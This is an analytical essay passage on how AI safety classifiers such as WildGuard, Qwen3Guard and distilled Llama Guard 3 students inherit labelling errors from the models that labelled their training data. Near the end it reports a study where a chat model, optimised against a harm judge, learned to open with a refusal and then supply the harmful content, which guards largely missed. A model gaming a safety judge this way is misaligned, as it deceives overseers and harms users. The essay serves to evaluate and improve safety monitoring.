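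Ferrao and colleagues then trained a student on the same prompts with each set of labels, keeping everything else fixed. The human labels raised the student's mean F1 from 0.800 to 0.811. This gain could be noise, because in another of their experiments the standard deviation across runs with different sampled training pairs was about 0.010.

### Where the student beats its teacher

XSTest is a benchmark made largely of harmless prompts that look harmful. Rao and colleagues collected model responses to its prompts, had people label them, and scored GPT-4 and WildGuard on those responses and on their own test set.

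| F1 | GPT-4 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Response harm, XSTest | 91.3 | 94.7 |
| Response harm, WildGuard test set | 77.3 | 75.4 |
| Refusal, XSTest | 98.1 | 92.8 |
| Refusal, WildGuard test set | 92.4 | 88.6 |
| Prompt harm, plain prompts, WildGuard test set | 93.4 | 91.7 |
| Prompt harm, adversarial prompts, WildGuard test set | 81.6 | 85.5 |

WildGuard's lead over GPT-4 on response harm in XSTest is fragile. The WildGuard paper gives the class counts as 368 harmful and 78 harmless responses in one place and the reverse in another. Only 271 of the responses comply with the request, so 78 is far more plausible as the harmful count. In that case, the F1 scores imply 8 errors for WildGuard and 13 or 14 for GPT-4. Three of the five other base models that Rao and colleagues trained on the same data scored below GPT-4 on this test.

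The lead over GPT-4 on adversarial prompts is firmer, because it held for all six base models. Training could have averaged out some of GPT-4's errors on these prompts, if they are scattered, which would explain part of the lead. The developers also made adversarial prompts by disguising plain ones whose intent they already knew. A label carried over from the plain version could therefore be right where GPT-4, given only the disguised version at test time, would misclassify it. When the developers removed the synthetic adversarial data from training, WildGuard's F1 on adversarial prompts fell to 77.1, below GPT-4's.

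Labels for one task can also improve performance on another. A version of WildGuard trained only to judge response harm scored 82.6 on XSTest, compared with 94.7 for the version trained on all three tasks. The refusal labels were the most reliable in the audit, and a model that recognises refusals can more easily recognise harmless responses.

WildGuard also benefits from similarities between its training and test data. Its own test set comes from the same generating process as its training data. The XSTest responses also partly resemble the training data, because the developers modelled harmless training prompts on XSTest's categories and added training responses of the kinds that an early version had misjudged.

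WildGuard is clearly worse than GPT-4 at identifying refusals. The XSTest scores imply about 7 errors for GPT-4 and about 25 for WildGuard, so at least 17 of WildGuard's errors fell on responses that GPT-4 judged correctly and were not inherited. GPT-4's refusal labels contained few errors for training to average out, and the rules are intricate. For example, a response that declines and then answers anyway counts as compliance. The choice of base model made little difference, as all six scored between 92.0 and 94.1. Even so, *PatchBench* (2026) later found that WildGuard's refusal verdicts matched the human majority 92.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.841, in line with agreement among the human evaluators.

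### Re-inspecting only the mismatches

Three people labelled each of the 1,725 prompt-response pairs in WildGuard's test set, and the majority vote set the label. Rao and colleagues then ran GPT-4 on the same pairs and inspected by hand those where its label differed from the human one. This check could catch the annotators' mistakes only where GPT-4 was right, so any mistakes they shared with GPT-4 went unreviewed.

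Suppose the human majority is wrong on 100 of 1,000 responses and GPT-4 is wrong on 150, including 60 of the same ones. The two disagree on 130 responses. The inspectors correct the 40 human errors among these but leave the 60 shared errors, where the two agree. GPT-4 then appears to be wrong on 90 responses, so its measured accuracy is 91%, although its true accuracy is 85%.

A student that copies all of GPT-4's errors would also score 91% on the test. A better student that avoids the 60 shared errors and repeats only the other 90 would have a true accuracy of 91%, but it would score 85% because the test counts its correct answers on those 60 responses as mistakes. The test would therefore rank it below the less accurate student.

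Rao and colleagues do not report how many labels they changed, so the size of this effect is unknown. One comparison by Ferrao and colleagues is consistent with it. WildGuard scored an F1 of 0.888 on its own test prompts, while GPT-5.4, a much newer general model, scored 0.880. Averaged over five benchmarks, GPT-5.4 led by 0.815 to 0.804. But WildGuard would also do best on its own test set if it had simply learned that set's definition of harm.

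### GLiGuard and a second layer of labels

*GLiGuard* presents a classifier with 0.3 billion parameters, less than a twentieth of WildGuard's size, trained on WildGuard's training set. Its appendix describes that set's labels for prompt safety, response safety and refusal as "human-annotated", which is true of WildGuard's test set but not of its training set. The error doesn't affect GLiGuard's benchmark scores, but a reader would take them as evidence of what a very small model can learn from human labels, when the model learned mostly from GPT-4's.

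The harm categories that GPT-4.1 added for GLiGuard also depend on GPT-4's labels. GPT-4.1 received only the texts already labelled unsafe, and none of its categories meant "harmless", so it had to assign a harm category even to texts that GPT-4 had wrongly flagged. Texts labelled safe automatically got the category "benign", so GPT-4.1 never received the harmful texts that GPT-4 had missed.

GLiGuard flags a text if it judges the text unsafe or assigns it a harm category. Both checks may have been trained on the same wrong GPT-4 label, so their errors may not be independent. Adding the category check raised F1 by 3.2 points on HarmBench's prompts but lowered it by 4.0 points on OpenAI's moderation benchmark. The category check can only add flags, so the drop must come from false alarms.

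*GLiGuard* attributes many of the classifier's apparent errors to bad benchmark labels, and some of its examples are convincing. One benchmark labels "I need a hit man. Can you find me one?" as safe. Another item, a request for Frodo Baggins's driver's licence number, is labelled unsafe. The classifier called it safe, as WildGuard's Captain Ahab example would have trained it to do, and here the benchmark seems wrong. But the inspection covered only texts on which the classifier and the benchmark disagreed. It left out harmless texts that both wrongly call unsafe, which would raise the false positive rate, so the paper's conclusion that the true rate is lower than the scores indicate does not follow.

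### How the record of the labeller gets lost

Other papers describe the same labels differently. *Trust The Typical* (2026) correctly calls the test set human-annotated and the training set GPT-4-labelled, and *PAM* (2025) also names GPT-4 as the source. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) calls WildGuardMix, the training and test sets together, "hybrid human and LLM-annotated", which is fair for the whole collection but doesn't specify that the human-annotated part is the test set. *FlexGuard* (2026), which also trains on the data, explains who labelled its other training set but gives only the size of WildGuard's.

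The names make it easy to mistake who labelled the data. "WildGuardMix" covers a training set and a test set with different labellers, and "annotator-written" means that annotators wrote the prompts, not that they labelled them. *The Ai2 Safety Toolkit* (Dziri, 2024), Ai2's announcement of the release, described the test set as human-annotated and gave the size of the training set without saying who labelled it. Someone who read only the announcement could easily assume that people had labelled both.

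When the dataset is reused, more of the record of where its labels came from is lost. *GuardReasoner* (2025) took all 86,759 items, gave GPT-4o each text with its "ground truth" label, and had it write reasoning that led to that label. Where a label was wrong, GPT-4o was asked to justify the mistake. In machine learning, "ground truth" often means only the label a model is trained to match, but the term reads as a claim that the label is correct.

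The resulting corpus has 127,465 examples, 68% of them from WildGuard. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) trains on this corpus, and *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) removes the reasoning and trains only on the verdicts. To find the source of those verdicts, a reader has to go back through GuardReasoner to an appendix of the WildGuard paper.

*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) trains a classifier called LR-GUARD with the help of a teacher, ARBITER, that was trained on WildGuard's data. On WildGuard's test prompts, ARBITER scores an F1 of 89.1 and LR-GUARD 88.9. If two of these classifiers agree that a text is harmful, that is weaker evidence than it seems, because both may have learned the same GPT-4 labels. One later project replaced those labels by having Llama Guard 3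 relabel the corpus.

Recording where labels came from is not difficult. *Aegis2.0* (2025) counts its 29,048 human-annotated examples separately from 5,200 with synthetic labels. Storing the labeller's name with each label would also preserve this information when someone merges the data into a larger corpus.

WildGuard's classifications also affect models that never trained on its data. *GR-SAP* (2026), which is about keeping a chatbot safe during further training, uses WildGuard as its guard model throughout. *aiXamine* (2025) scores chatbots on 574 harmful prompts from WildGuard's test set. Three annotators vetted each prompt, but WildGuard alone classifies the chatbots' responses. Response harm is the task on which GPT-4's labels agreed least with people's.

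## Qwen3Guard, labelled by a vote of Qwen models

The HarmBench classifier and WildGuard both learned mostly from GPT-4. Alibaba's Qwen team instead used several Qwen models to label data for Qwen3Guard, a family of safety classifiers released in the autumn of 2025. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the models judged each unlabelled text, and a vote among them set the label. Voting corrects a mistake that one model makes alone, but not one that most of the models share.

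Qwen3Guard comes in sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Besides "safe" and "unsafe", it has a third label, "controversial", for texts whose harmfulness depends on context or the operator's policy.

### How the vote worked

The training set has over 1.19 million samples in many languages, some labelled by people. The team had language models write prompts for each category of harm. It paired unsafe prompts with safe ones of similar wording, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the student would not learn to flag the words they share. Chat models seldom write harmful responses, so the team used base models, which have not learned to refuse, to generate them.

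The team then used models including Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Qwen3-235B-A22B to label the unlabelled texts, and combined their labels by a voting rule, with a small set of human-labelled samples as a reference. The resulting safety labels had an F1 above 0.9 on human-annotated validation data. The team does not give the number of voters, the voting rule or the size of the validation set, or say whether the validation samples were also the reference samples. If they were, the score somewhat overstates the labels' accuracy. Even if the score is accurate, an F1 of 0.9 could hide a large systematic error, as could GPT-4's 82% agreement with people on WildGuard's response labels.

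### Independent and shared errors

Suppose three voters label 1,000 texts, half of them unsafe, and each voter mislabels 100. If their errors are independent, at least two voters are wrong on 2.8% of texts (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³), so the majority vote makes about 28 errors. Now suppose all three wrongly flag the same 50 pieces of banter, and each voter's other 50 errors fall independently among the remaining 950 texts.

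| | Independent errors | 50 shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by each voter | 100 | 100 |
| Errors by the vote | 28 | 58 |
| Texts that all three get wrong | 1 | 50 |
| Error rate when all three agree | 0.1% | 5.8% |
| F1 of the vote on human labels | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Voting improves the labels in both cases, and both votes would pass a test that requires an F1 above 0.9. A student would mostly average out the 28 scattered errors, but it would learn the 50 that all fall on banter. Voting removed nearly all of the errors that training could have removed anyway.

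Models from the same company tend to share more errors than models from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared over 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. A safe-or-unsafe verdict has only one wrong option, so a more relevant figure is how often two models give the same wrong answer on questions that at least one of them gets wrong. This corresponds to the error overlap. For a pair of average accuracy from different companies, it was 0.24 on each of two leaderboards. Pairs from the same company scored 0.08 higher on one leaderboard and 0.03 higher on the other. Where the architecture was known, pairs that shared it scored a further 0.08 higher.

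More accurate pairs of models also agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend in 130 models, comparing only models from different developers. Stronger voters would therefore make fewer errors but could share a larger proportion of them.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much correlated errors weaken a vote. Nine models from seven developers judged how two sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The effective number of independent votes is k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of voters and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With φ at 0.39, the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they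 were wrong 9.1% of the time.

Kohli's results suggest that a mixed panel would have helped Qwen only a little. Pairs of models from the same developer had a φ of about 0.44, and other pairs had 0.39. By the formula, three voters from one developer are worth 1.6 independent votes, and three from different developers are worth 1.7. However, Kohli's panel had only two same-developer pairs, the gap was wider on a second task, and neither task was safety labelling. *GuardTrace-VL* (2025) used a mixed panel for safety labels, with one model each from Google, Mistral and Qwen.

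In other studies, too, voting helped less than it would if the models' errors were independent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) found that voting among five models slightly reduced agreement with human consensus labels on harmful content in social media posts about US elections.

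Qwen's human-labelled samples could have improved the voting rule, for instance by giving more weight to the better models. But if every model gives the same wrong verdict, no weighting can produce the right one. Kohli tried weighting the judges by their measured accuracy and also tried another standard method, but neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the actual vote and a vote of independent judges.

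### Where "controversial" comes from

The team got most of the "controversial" labels from disagreements between pairs of models it trained, not from the voters or the annotators. It split the data into halves and trained two models on each half, one with extra safe samples and one with extra unsafe samples. Each pair then labelled the other half, and the team marked a text "controversial" if the two models disagreed.

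The Qwen3Guard Technical Report is inconsistent about which training mix produces the stricter model. It notes that doubling the safe samples made a model more permissive, but lists the model with extra safe samples as the "strict" one, which tends to answer "unsafe". Let q be the share of some kind of text that is labelled unsafe. If every safe sample counts twice, the student's predicted probability of "unsafe" converges to q / (q + 2(1 − q)), which is above one half only when q is above 2/3. If every unsafe sample counts twice, it converges to 2q / (2q + 1 − q), which is above one half when q is above 1/3. Extra safe samples therefore make a model more permissive, and the report probably swaps the two descriptions.

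With these ratios, "controversial" would cover the kinds of text that the vote labelled unsafe between one third and two thirds of the time. (The team set its actual ratios on validation data and did not publish them.) The category measures how inconsistent the labels are, whether because people disagree about such texts or because the voting models were erratic.

This stage softens the label on shared errors that the voters make about half the time, but not on those they make almost always. If the vote wrongly flagged 60% of banter, the banter would be relabelled "controversial", and an operator could choose to let it through. If the vote flagged 95%, both models would learn to flag banter and the label would stay "unsafe".

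### Relabelling with Qwen3-32B

The team then split the data again and used models trained on one half to correct the labels of the other, with Qwen3-32B as the teacher. It measured the effect on the 4-billion-parameter classifier in strict mode, which counts "controversial" as unsafe, and in loose mode, which counts it as safe.

| Average change in F1, in points | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| Seven prompt benchmarks | +0.47 | +1.10 |
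| Seven response benchmarks | +0.50 | +0.76 |

According to the team, relabelling filtered out noisy annotations and so made the classes easier to separate. The benchmark labels did not come from Qwen models, so the gains do not just reflect closer agreement with the teacher. But the gains are small and uneven. In strict mode, F1 rose by 3.3 points on ToxicChat, while the changes on the other six prompt benchmarks add up to zero. The team reports no repeated runs, and in Ferrao and colleagues' experiments with a different classifier, just resampling the training data changed F1 by about a point.

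Filtering noise would produce gains like these, but such a small average improvement doesn't show whether shared errors decreased, and relabelling can make them worse. Splitting the data stops a model from memorising the labels it is about to correct, but the model can still learn a pattern present in both halves. Suppose the vote wrongly labelled 80% of banter unsafe. A model trained on one half would learn to flag all banter, and would then change the 20% of correct labels in the other half to wrong ones. The classes would become easier to separate, as the team describes, but the labels would be less accurate. Qwen3-32B could prevent this if it judged banter correctly, but it belongs to the same family as the voters and may share their error. The team does not report how many labels changed, or whether people agreed with the changes.

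Qwen3Guard's errors can pass to Qwen3Guard-Stream, a version that checks a response while a chatbot is still writing it. Its training data must mark the point where a response turns unsafe. To find that point, the team had several models continue each partial response, and the main version of Qwen3Guard judged the continuations. The team marked the first point at which Qwen3Guard flagged at least 85% of the continuations and Qwen3-235B-A22B, one of the original voters, also judged the partial text unsafe. This second check removes some false alarms but leaves those that both models share. On 813 responses labelled by people, the first flag fell in the right sentence nearly 86% of the time, after the team had dropped responses on which the annotators were inconsistent.

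### A different policy or an error

A classifier can disagree with human labels because it is wrong or because the annotators followed another policy. Qwen3Guard's two modes help to tell these apart. These are the F1 scores of the largest version on two benchmarks of prompts:

| | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |

The classifier's verdicts are identical in both columns, and only the treatment of "controversial" changes. Much of the disagreement behind Qwen3Guard's poor strict score on ToxicChat is over prompts that it marked controversial. ToxicChat's annotators tended to call those prompts safe, while Aegis's tended to call them unsafe, so no single boundary suits both. A 4-billion-parameter version trained without the "controversial" label scored 71.1 on ToxicChat and 86.1 on Aegis, while one trained with it scored 80.9 and 90.9 in the better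 mode for each. Qwen presents the label as a way for operators to adjust strictness to their own rules. *Iris Content Guard* (2026), which uses Qwen3Guard as a reference point for a newer classifier, also scores it in both modes.

If the voters almost always misjudged the banter, Qwen3Guard would label it "unsafe", and switching modes would not help. The test is imperfect, because an error that the voters make half the time would be labelled "controversial" and mistaken for a difference of policy.

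The share of harmful prompts in a dataset also matters. Flagging an extra group of texts raises F1 only if the group's share of truly unsafe texts exceeds half the current F1, or about 41% for ToxicChat in loose mode. Harmful prompts are rare in ToxicChat, so a borderline group there would probably contain a smaller share of them than elsewhere, even if every annotator followed the same policy. People would have to label the same texts under both sets of rules to isolate the effect of policy.

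The two modes also complicate comparisons with other classifiers. The team's main reported average of 90.0 on English prompts uses whichever mode scored better on each benchmark, which can't be known without the test labels. With the same mode on every benchmark, the average is 86.2 (strict) or 86.3 (loose), slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, an earlier classifier. An operator who knows its own policy can reasonably choose a mode in advance.

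Policy matters even more on Qwen's in-house Chinese test of politically sensitive prompts, where the largest Qwen3Guard scored 88.6 in strict mode and WildGuard scored 17.8. Qwen's policy has a category for false information about governments and public figures. WildGuard was trained on a different policy, so its low score is weak evidence that it makes mistakes. Qwen3Guard's high score is also weak evidence of accuracy, because an in-house test may share the assumptions behind the training labels. If the Qwen models that voted on the labels labelled some true but sensitive statements as false, outside annotators would be more likely to notice.

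### Harmful responses that a safety judge had passed

In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) looked directly for harm that automatic judges miss. They trained a Llama chat model to score well with Jev, a commercial model that returns the probability that a response is harmful. Two annotators then labelled 200 responses from the end of training. Ten of the responses that Jev had passed with at least 93% confidence were harmful by the final human label. Qwen3Guard labelled two of these ten "unsafe". Two frontier models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each caught only one, the same response in both cases.

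Ten cases are far too few to estimate a detection rate. Even in a random sample, one catch in ten would be compatible with a true rate from below 1% to about 45%. This sample was also not random, because Lee and colleagues deliberately included 60 responses that Jev had passed and Qwen3Guard had marked "unsafe" or "controversial". Eight of the ten cases came from those 60, so strict mode would have caught eight, while loose mode caught two. Both counts probably overstate how well Qwen3Guard detects such cases, because the sample contained far more of its flagged responses than ordinary output would.

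The human labels are doubtful as well. The two annotators' kappa was 0.21, and none of the ten responses was labelled harmful by both. When they disagreed, one annotator's label was used. Some of these "misses" may therefore be disagreements about how bad a response must be to count as harmful, like those between ToxicChat and Aegis.

A larger comparison by Lee and colleagues used responses from WildGuard's human-labelled test set. Jev confidently labelled 30 of the 267 harmful responses as safe. Llama Guard 3 also missed 15 of those 30, and WildGuard missed 16. If their errors had been independent of Jev's, each would have missed about three or four. These classifiers come from different developers, so shared misses do not necessarily come from a common model family or teacher.

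Lee and colleagues also found a possible systematic gap in Qwen3Guard. When they trained the chat model against WildGuard instead of Jev, it began to open responses with a refusal and then supply what the user asked for. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b flagged many of these responses, but Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 "unsafe". No one checked them by hand, so gpt-oss-120b may have been too strict. If people did find them harmful, the next step would be to run the original Qwen voters on the same responses. It would suggest that Qwen3Guard inherited the gap if the voters also passed them, and would rule out inheritance as the main cause if they caught them.

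## Llama Guard 3 distilled into classifiers that run on a CPU

All the classifiers in the last three sections are language models, and most need a graphics processor to answer quickly. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026), Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues at Quickium, a Brazilian company, wanted a classifier that answers in milliseconds on a CPU. They had Meta's Llama Guard 3, with 8 billion parameters, label about 97,000 prompts, and trained six very different student models on the labels. They then scored the teacher and the students on the same 6,361 test prompts.

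The researchers mapped Llama Guard 3's hazards to seven categories: physical harm, hate and defamation, sexual content, self-harm, sensitive information, harmful advice and nonviolent crime. The simplest student applies logistic regression to counts of words and short character strings. TextCNN and BiLSTM are small neural networks trained from scratch, while MiniLM and DistilBERT are compact pretrained models. The largest student, a 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, generates its verdict as text. Each of the other five outputs a separate score for each category. DistilBERT takes about 24 milliseconds per prompt on a desktop CPU.

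### Where the test labels came from

Cruz Filho and colleagues insist that the teacher must not label the test prompts, because every score would then measure only agreement with the teacher.

However, they used the same benchmark to choose the teacher. They ran several candidate guard models on it and picked Llama Guard 3 8B, which had the highest macro-F1 (the plain average of the seven categories' F1 scores) and the fewest false alarms. This method tends to overstate the winner's performance, because part of its lead may come from luck on those particular prompts. The teacher's macro-F1 was 0.517 in the selection run and 0.556 in the final test, so the two runs also differed in some way.

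None of the test labels came from the teacher, but most did not come from people's verdicts on the prompts either. The main part of the test is 1,176 prompts from an MLCommons benchmark. According to *AILuminate* (2025), suppliers wrote these prompts to order, a fixed number for each hazard, so a prompt's label is the hazard its writer was trying to provoke. Under the benchmark's guidance, annotators judge a chatbot's response, not the prompt.

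Another 3,000 test prompts come from *ALERT* (2024), which assigned categories by keyword and used a general-purpose classifier for ambiguous cases. This was right for 94 of 100 sampled prompts. ALERT included prompts without a keyword only if the original Llama Guard, the teacher's predecessor, classified them as relevant to safety. If the two models miss the same kind of harmful prompt, ALERT will contain few examples of it, and the test will understate the teacher's misses. Some of ALERT's labels are also doubtful. For example, it includes a question about how to buy a rifle in the United States, and a classifier that labels this question safe is counted as missing a harmful prompt.

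A further 1,585 prompts form a development slice, drawn partly from *SALAD-Bench* (2024), where three language models had to agree on each question's category. The models' labels matched human labels on 94.3% of a sample. The last 600 prompts are harmless. The researchers held them back from the training datasets, favouring prompts that look harmful.

Cruz Filho and colleagues then mapped each benchmark's categories onto their own seven, and nobody compared the results with human judgement. They acknowledge this, but argue that a mapping error would affect all the models alike and leave their ranking unchanged. However, an error could change the ranking, because it would raise the scores of models that make the same mistake.

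### Seven models on the same prompts

The brackets in this table show 95% intervals. The intervals for recall are calculated from the published counts, and the paper reports recall for only two of the student models.

| | Macro-F1, main slice | False positive rate, harmless prompts | Recall, all harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B (teacher) | 0.556 (0.524–0.586) | 4.8% (3.2–6.5) | 73.6% (72.5–74.8) |
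| Word counts | 0.529 (0.499–0.553) | 25.2% (21.7–28.5) | – |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.503 (0.472–0.535) | 3.8% (2.3–5.3) | 70.8% (69.6–72.0) |
| DistilBERT, 66 million | 0.500 (0.468–0.529) | 10.3% (8.0–12.8) | 77.1% (76.0–78.2) |
| MiniLM, 22 million | 0.499 (0.468–0.527) | 20.7% (17.5–23.8) | – |
| TextCNN, 4 million | 0.451 (0.420–0.479) | 20.8% (17.7–24.5) | – |
| BiLSTM, 4 million | 0.439 (0.409–0.468) | 20.3% (17.2–24.0) | – |

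The main slice contains no harmless prompts, so flagging too much barely lowers a classifier's score there. This helps explain why the word-count model has the best macro-F1 of the student models even though it flags a quarter of the harmless prompts.

The teacher misses about a quarter of the harmful prompts in Quickium's test, but Meta's model card, *Llama Guard 3 8B* (2024), reports 94.3% recall on English prompts. Meta's test follows the policy that the model learned, and the card warns that any guard model should do better on such a test. Some of the teacher's misses are therefore probably disagreements with Quickium's test labels, like the rifle question, rather than failures to recognise harm.

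### False alarms depend on the student

The teacher flagged 29 of the 600 harmless prompts, the word-count model flagged about 151, and DistilBERT flagged 62. The teacher therefore correctly judged at least 122 of the prompts that the word-count model wrongly flagged, and at least 33 of those that DistilBERT wrongly flagged. Most of the two models' false positives cannot be inherited, at least not as copies of the teacher's verdicts.

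Qwen2.5 raised 23, slightly fewer than its teacher. The intervals overlap, although the abstract presents the result as an improvement. The difference is clear only against the smaller Llama Guard 3 1B, which flagged 11.5%. The students also had an advantage on this slice because they had trained on other prompts from the same datasets.

The training method also contributed to the false alarms. Only about 1,300 of the 97,000 training prompts had a self-harm label, so the researchers gave the rare positive examples of each category extra weight. The weight w is the square root of the ratio of negative to positive examples, about 8.6 for self-harm. Like Qwen's doubled samples, it moves the tipping point, in this case from 50% to 1/(1 + w), or about 10% for self-harm. If the teacher wrongly labelled 150 of the 1,000 jokes in the banter example as self-harm, the student could learn to flag all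 1,000.

Training without the weights lowered TextCNN's false positive rate from 16.7% to 9.0%, but it also lowered recall on harmful prompts from 48.7% to 26.0%. It is unclear how the weights would apply to Qwen2.5, which writes its verdict instead of scoring each category. If Qwen2.5 was trained without them, that could explain its low false positive rate better than its architecture does.

Architecture more directly affected how often the students assigned several hazard categories to one prompt. Llama Guard 3, the teacher, can do this, but it gave two categories to only 13 of 25,997 unsafe prompts in the commercially usable part of the training data. Qwen2.5 reproduced this pattern and never gave two categories in the test. The students with separate outputs gave two or three in 4.5% to 8.2% of their unsafe verdicts, because their design allows several scores to pass the threshold together.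 The test cannot show which behaviour is better, since every test prompt has a single category.

### Weak on the same categories

The F1 scores by category on the main slice show a different pattern from the false alarms. The table includes Llama Guard 3 1B, which the researchers tested but did not use as the main teacher.

| | Llama Guard 3 8B (teacher) | Llama Guard 3 1B | Qwen2.5 | DistilBERT | MiniLM |
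|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 0.775 | 0.610 | 0.698 | 0.703 | 0.668 |
| Sexual content | 0.734 | 0.762 | 0.631 | 0.646 | 0.664 |
| Self-harm | 0.684 | 0.616 | 0.542 | 0.671 | 0.663 |
| Hate and defamation | 0.513 | 0.634 | 0.463 | 0.482 | 0.480 |
| Harmful advice | 0.416 | 0.407 | 0.419 | 0.309 | 0.294 |
| Sensitive information | 0.389 | 0.417 | 0.416 | 0.366 | 0.424 |
| Nonviolent crime | 0.384 | 0.366 | 0.354 | 0.323 | 0.296 |

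Cruz Filho and colleagues blame the category definitions, especially the one for harmful advice. Every model, from the 4-million-parameter networks to the teacher, scored an F1 of only about 0.20 on that category in the full benchmark. They reason that the category itself is probably at fault, since the failure depends on neither model size nor architecture. They had widened it beyond MLCommons's "specialized advice" to cover any harm that takes the form of advice. Such prompts are hard to distinguish from ordinary requests for advice or from prompts about the crime itself.

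But all the students learned from one teacher, so inheriting its errors would also make them all fail in the same way. Cruz Filho and colleagues call the teacher "a ceiling" whose blind spots propagate to every student. As with the HarmBench classifiers, telling the two explanations apart would require a student trained on human labels for the same prompts, and they didn't train one.

The effects of the category's definition and the teacher's labels are also hard to separate here. Llama Guard 3 detects only its own hazard categories, so a training prompt got the label "harmful advice" only when the teacher detected specialized advice. Apart from a few later corrections, the students had no labels for the rest of the category, whether or not it was well defined.

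The wider definition cannot explain the weak scores on the main slice either. That slice has 76 harmful-advice prompts, which matches the 100 specialized-advice prompts MLCommons supplied minus the 24 about elections that the researchers excluded. These prompts fit the narrow definition that Cruz Filho and colleagues now recommend, yet the teacher's F1 on them is only 0.416. The test labels may be the problem. Under *AILuminate*'s rules, a chatbot may give medical or legal advice if it adds a disclaimer, so the hazard is the missing disclaimer, and the question itself may be ordinary. A classifier that calls such a question safe is arguably right, but the test counts it as wrong.

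For some categories, the text alone may not contain enough information to judge it. Meta notes that judging defamation or intellectual property may require up-to-date factual knowledge. Half of the main slice's prompts on hate and defamation come from the defamation category, and half of its prompts on sensitive information come from the intellectual property category.

The scores for hate and defamation are the best hint that the students inherited a weakness from the teacher. The teacher scored 0.513 and the three students between 0.463 and 0.482, while Llama Guard 3 1B reached 0.634, so a higher score was possible on this test. Llama Guard 3 1B flags more readily than the teacher, which could have helped it, but DistilBERT has almost as high a false positive rate and scored only 0.482. The students' low scores might also reflect their own limits, since all three are smaller than Llama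 Guard 3 1B.

Knowing how much the teacher's errors overlap with Qwen2.5's would add to this evidence. The teacher missed 1,520 harmful prompts and Qwen2.5 missed 1,683. If their misses were independent, we would expect them to share about 444, an overlap of 0.16. The totals alone allow anything from 0 to 0.90. The researchers could calculate the overlap because they saved every model's verdict on every prompt, but the paper does not report it.

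### Correcting the teacher by rule

Cruz Filho and colleagues found two of Llama Guard 3's failures without asking anyone to label prompts, because they knew the correct labels for some training data from its origin. A set of 1,711 synthetic financial texts was made to contain personal data, but Llama Guard 3 often failed to label them as sensitive information. The requests in HarmBench and AdvBench were written to be harmful, but Llama Guard 3 labeled about 240 of them safe.

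The researchers corrected both by rule. They added the sensitive-information label to all 1,711 financial texts. For each harmful request that the teacher had passed, they used Llama Guard 3 1B's label if it flagged the request, which resolved about 140 cases. They labeled another 11 using the original dataset's categories. They dropped the remaining 90, which both versions of Llama Guard had missed, from the training data because the students have no way to represent "unsafe, category unknown".

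The rule for personal data may have changed the policy more than it corrected an error. Meta defines the privacy hazard as a response containing nonpublic information that could undermine someone's physical, digital or financial security. A text that merely contains a name and an address may not meet that definition, in which case Llama Guard 3 applied its own policy correctly.

Removing all the corrections changed little. TextCNN's macro-F1 rose from 0.422 to 0.443 on the main slice and fell from 0.534 to 0.521 on ALERT. Its false positive rate rose from 16.7% to 17.3%. Cruz Filho and colleagues conclude that the corrections make the labels more accurate at no measurable cost, which is fair. But the experiment was too weak to show whether they reduced inherited bias:

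- It used one run of one of the weakest students. TextCNN's macro-F1 on the main slice is 0.451 in the paper's main results and 0.422 in the ablation, a larger gap than the one the corrections made.
- The corrections affected at most about 1,950 of 75,112 training prompts, or 2.6%.
- The paper gives the ablation's F1 for self-harm but not for sensitive information, the category that most of the corrections concern. Even that score might not have moved, because the test prompts in this category are attempts to get private or copyrighted material out of a chatbot, which differ from financial texts.

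Such rules also correct labels only in a particular dataset, whereas a systematic error affects a kind of text wherever it occurs. Suppose the training data contains 1,000 harmful requests of a kind that the teacher always passes, and 150 of them are in HarmBench and AdvBench. The correction gives the right label to only those 15%. A student trained without extra weight on unsafe examples will still pass all 1,000 if it cannot tell the 150 from the rest. Extra weight could make it flag them all, but would also make it flag safe kinds of text that the teacher wrongly flags 15% of the time.

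### HarmAug, an earlier student of Llama Guard 3

Two years earlier, *HarmAug* (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2024) had distilled Llama Guard 3 into a version of DeBERTa with 435 million parameters. It used WildGuard's training set with its original labels, mostly GPT-4's, and added 100,000 prompts written by a small language model. Each new prompt appeared three times: with a refusal, with a harmful response and with no response. Llama Guard 3 labelled all three versions.

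Their loss combines the two parts of the standard distillation loss:

(1 − λ) × (divergence of the student from the teacher) + λ × (cross-entropy on the dataset's label).

Lee and colleagues set λ, the weight on the dataset's labels, to 0.5, so the student's best output is the average of what it would learn from each source of labels alone. If Llama Guard 3 flags 80% of a kind of text and GPT-4 flagged 10%, the student outputs 0.45 and passes it. GPT-4's labels can therefore cancel an error that only Llama Guard 3 makes, but not one that both models make.

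For the synthetic prompts, the "dataset's label" is Llama Guard 3's own verdict. Both parts of the loss therefore train the student to match Llama Guard 3, with no independent label to correct the teacher's mistakes. These prompts supplied about 300,000 training items, compared with fewer than 90,000 from WildGuard's data.

Lee and colleagues tried soft labels at several levels of smoothing, but hard labels worked best. They measured F1 on four benchmarks, averaging three runs for the student:

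| | Llama Guard 3 (teacher) | WildGuard | Student without synthetic prompts | Student with synthetic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation benchmark | 0.806 | 0.727 | 0.709 | 0.724 |
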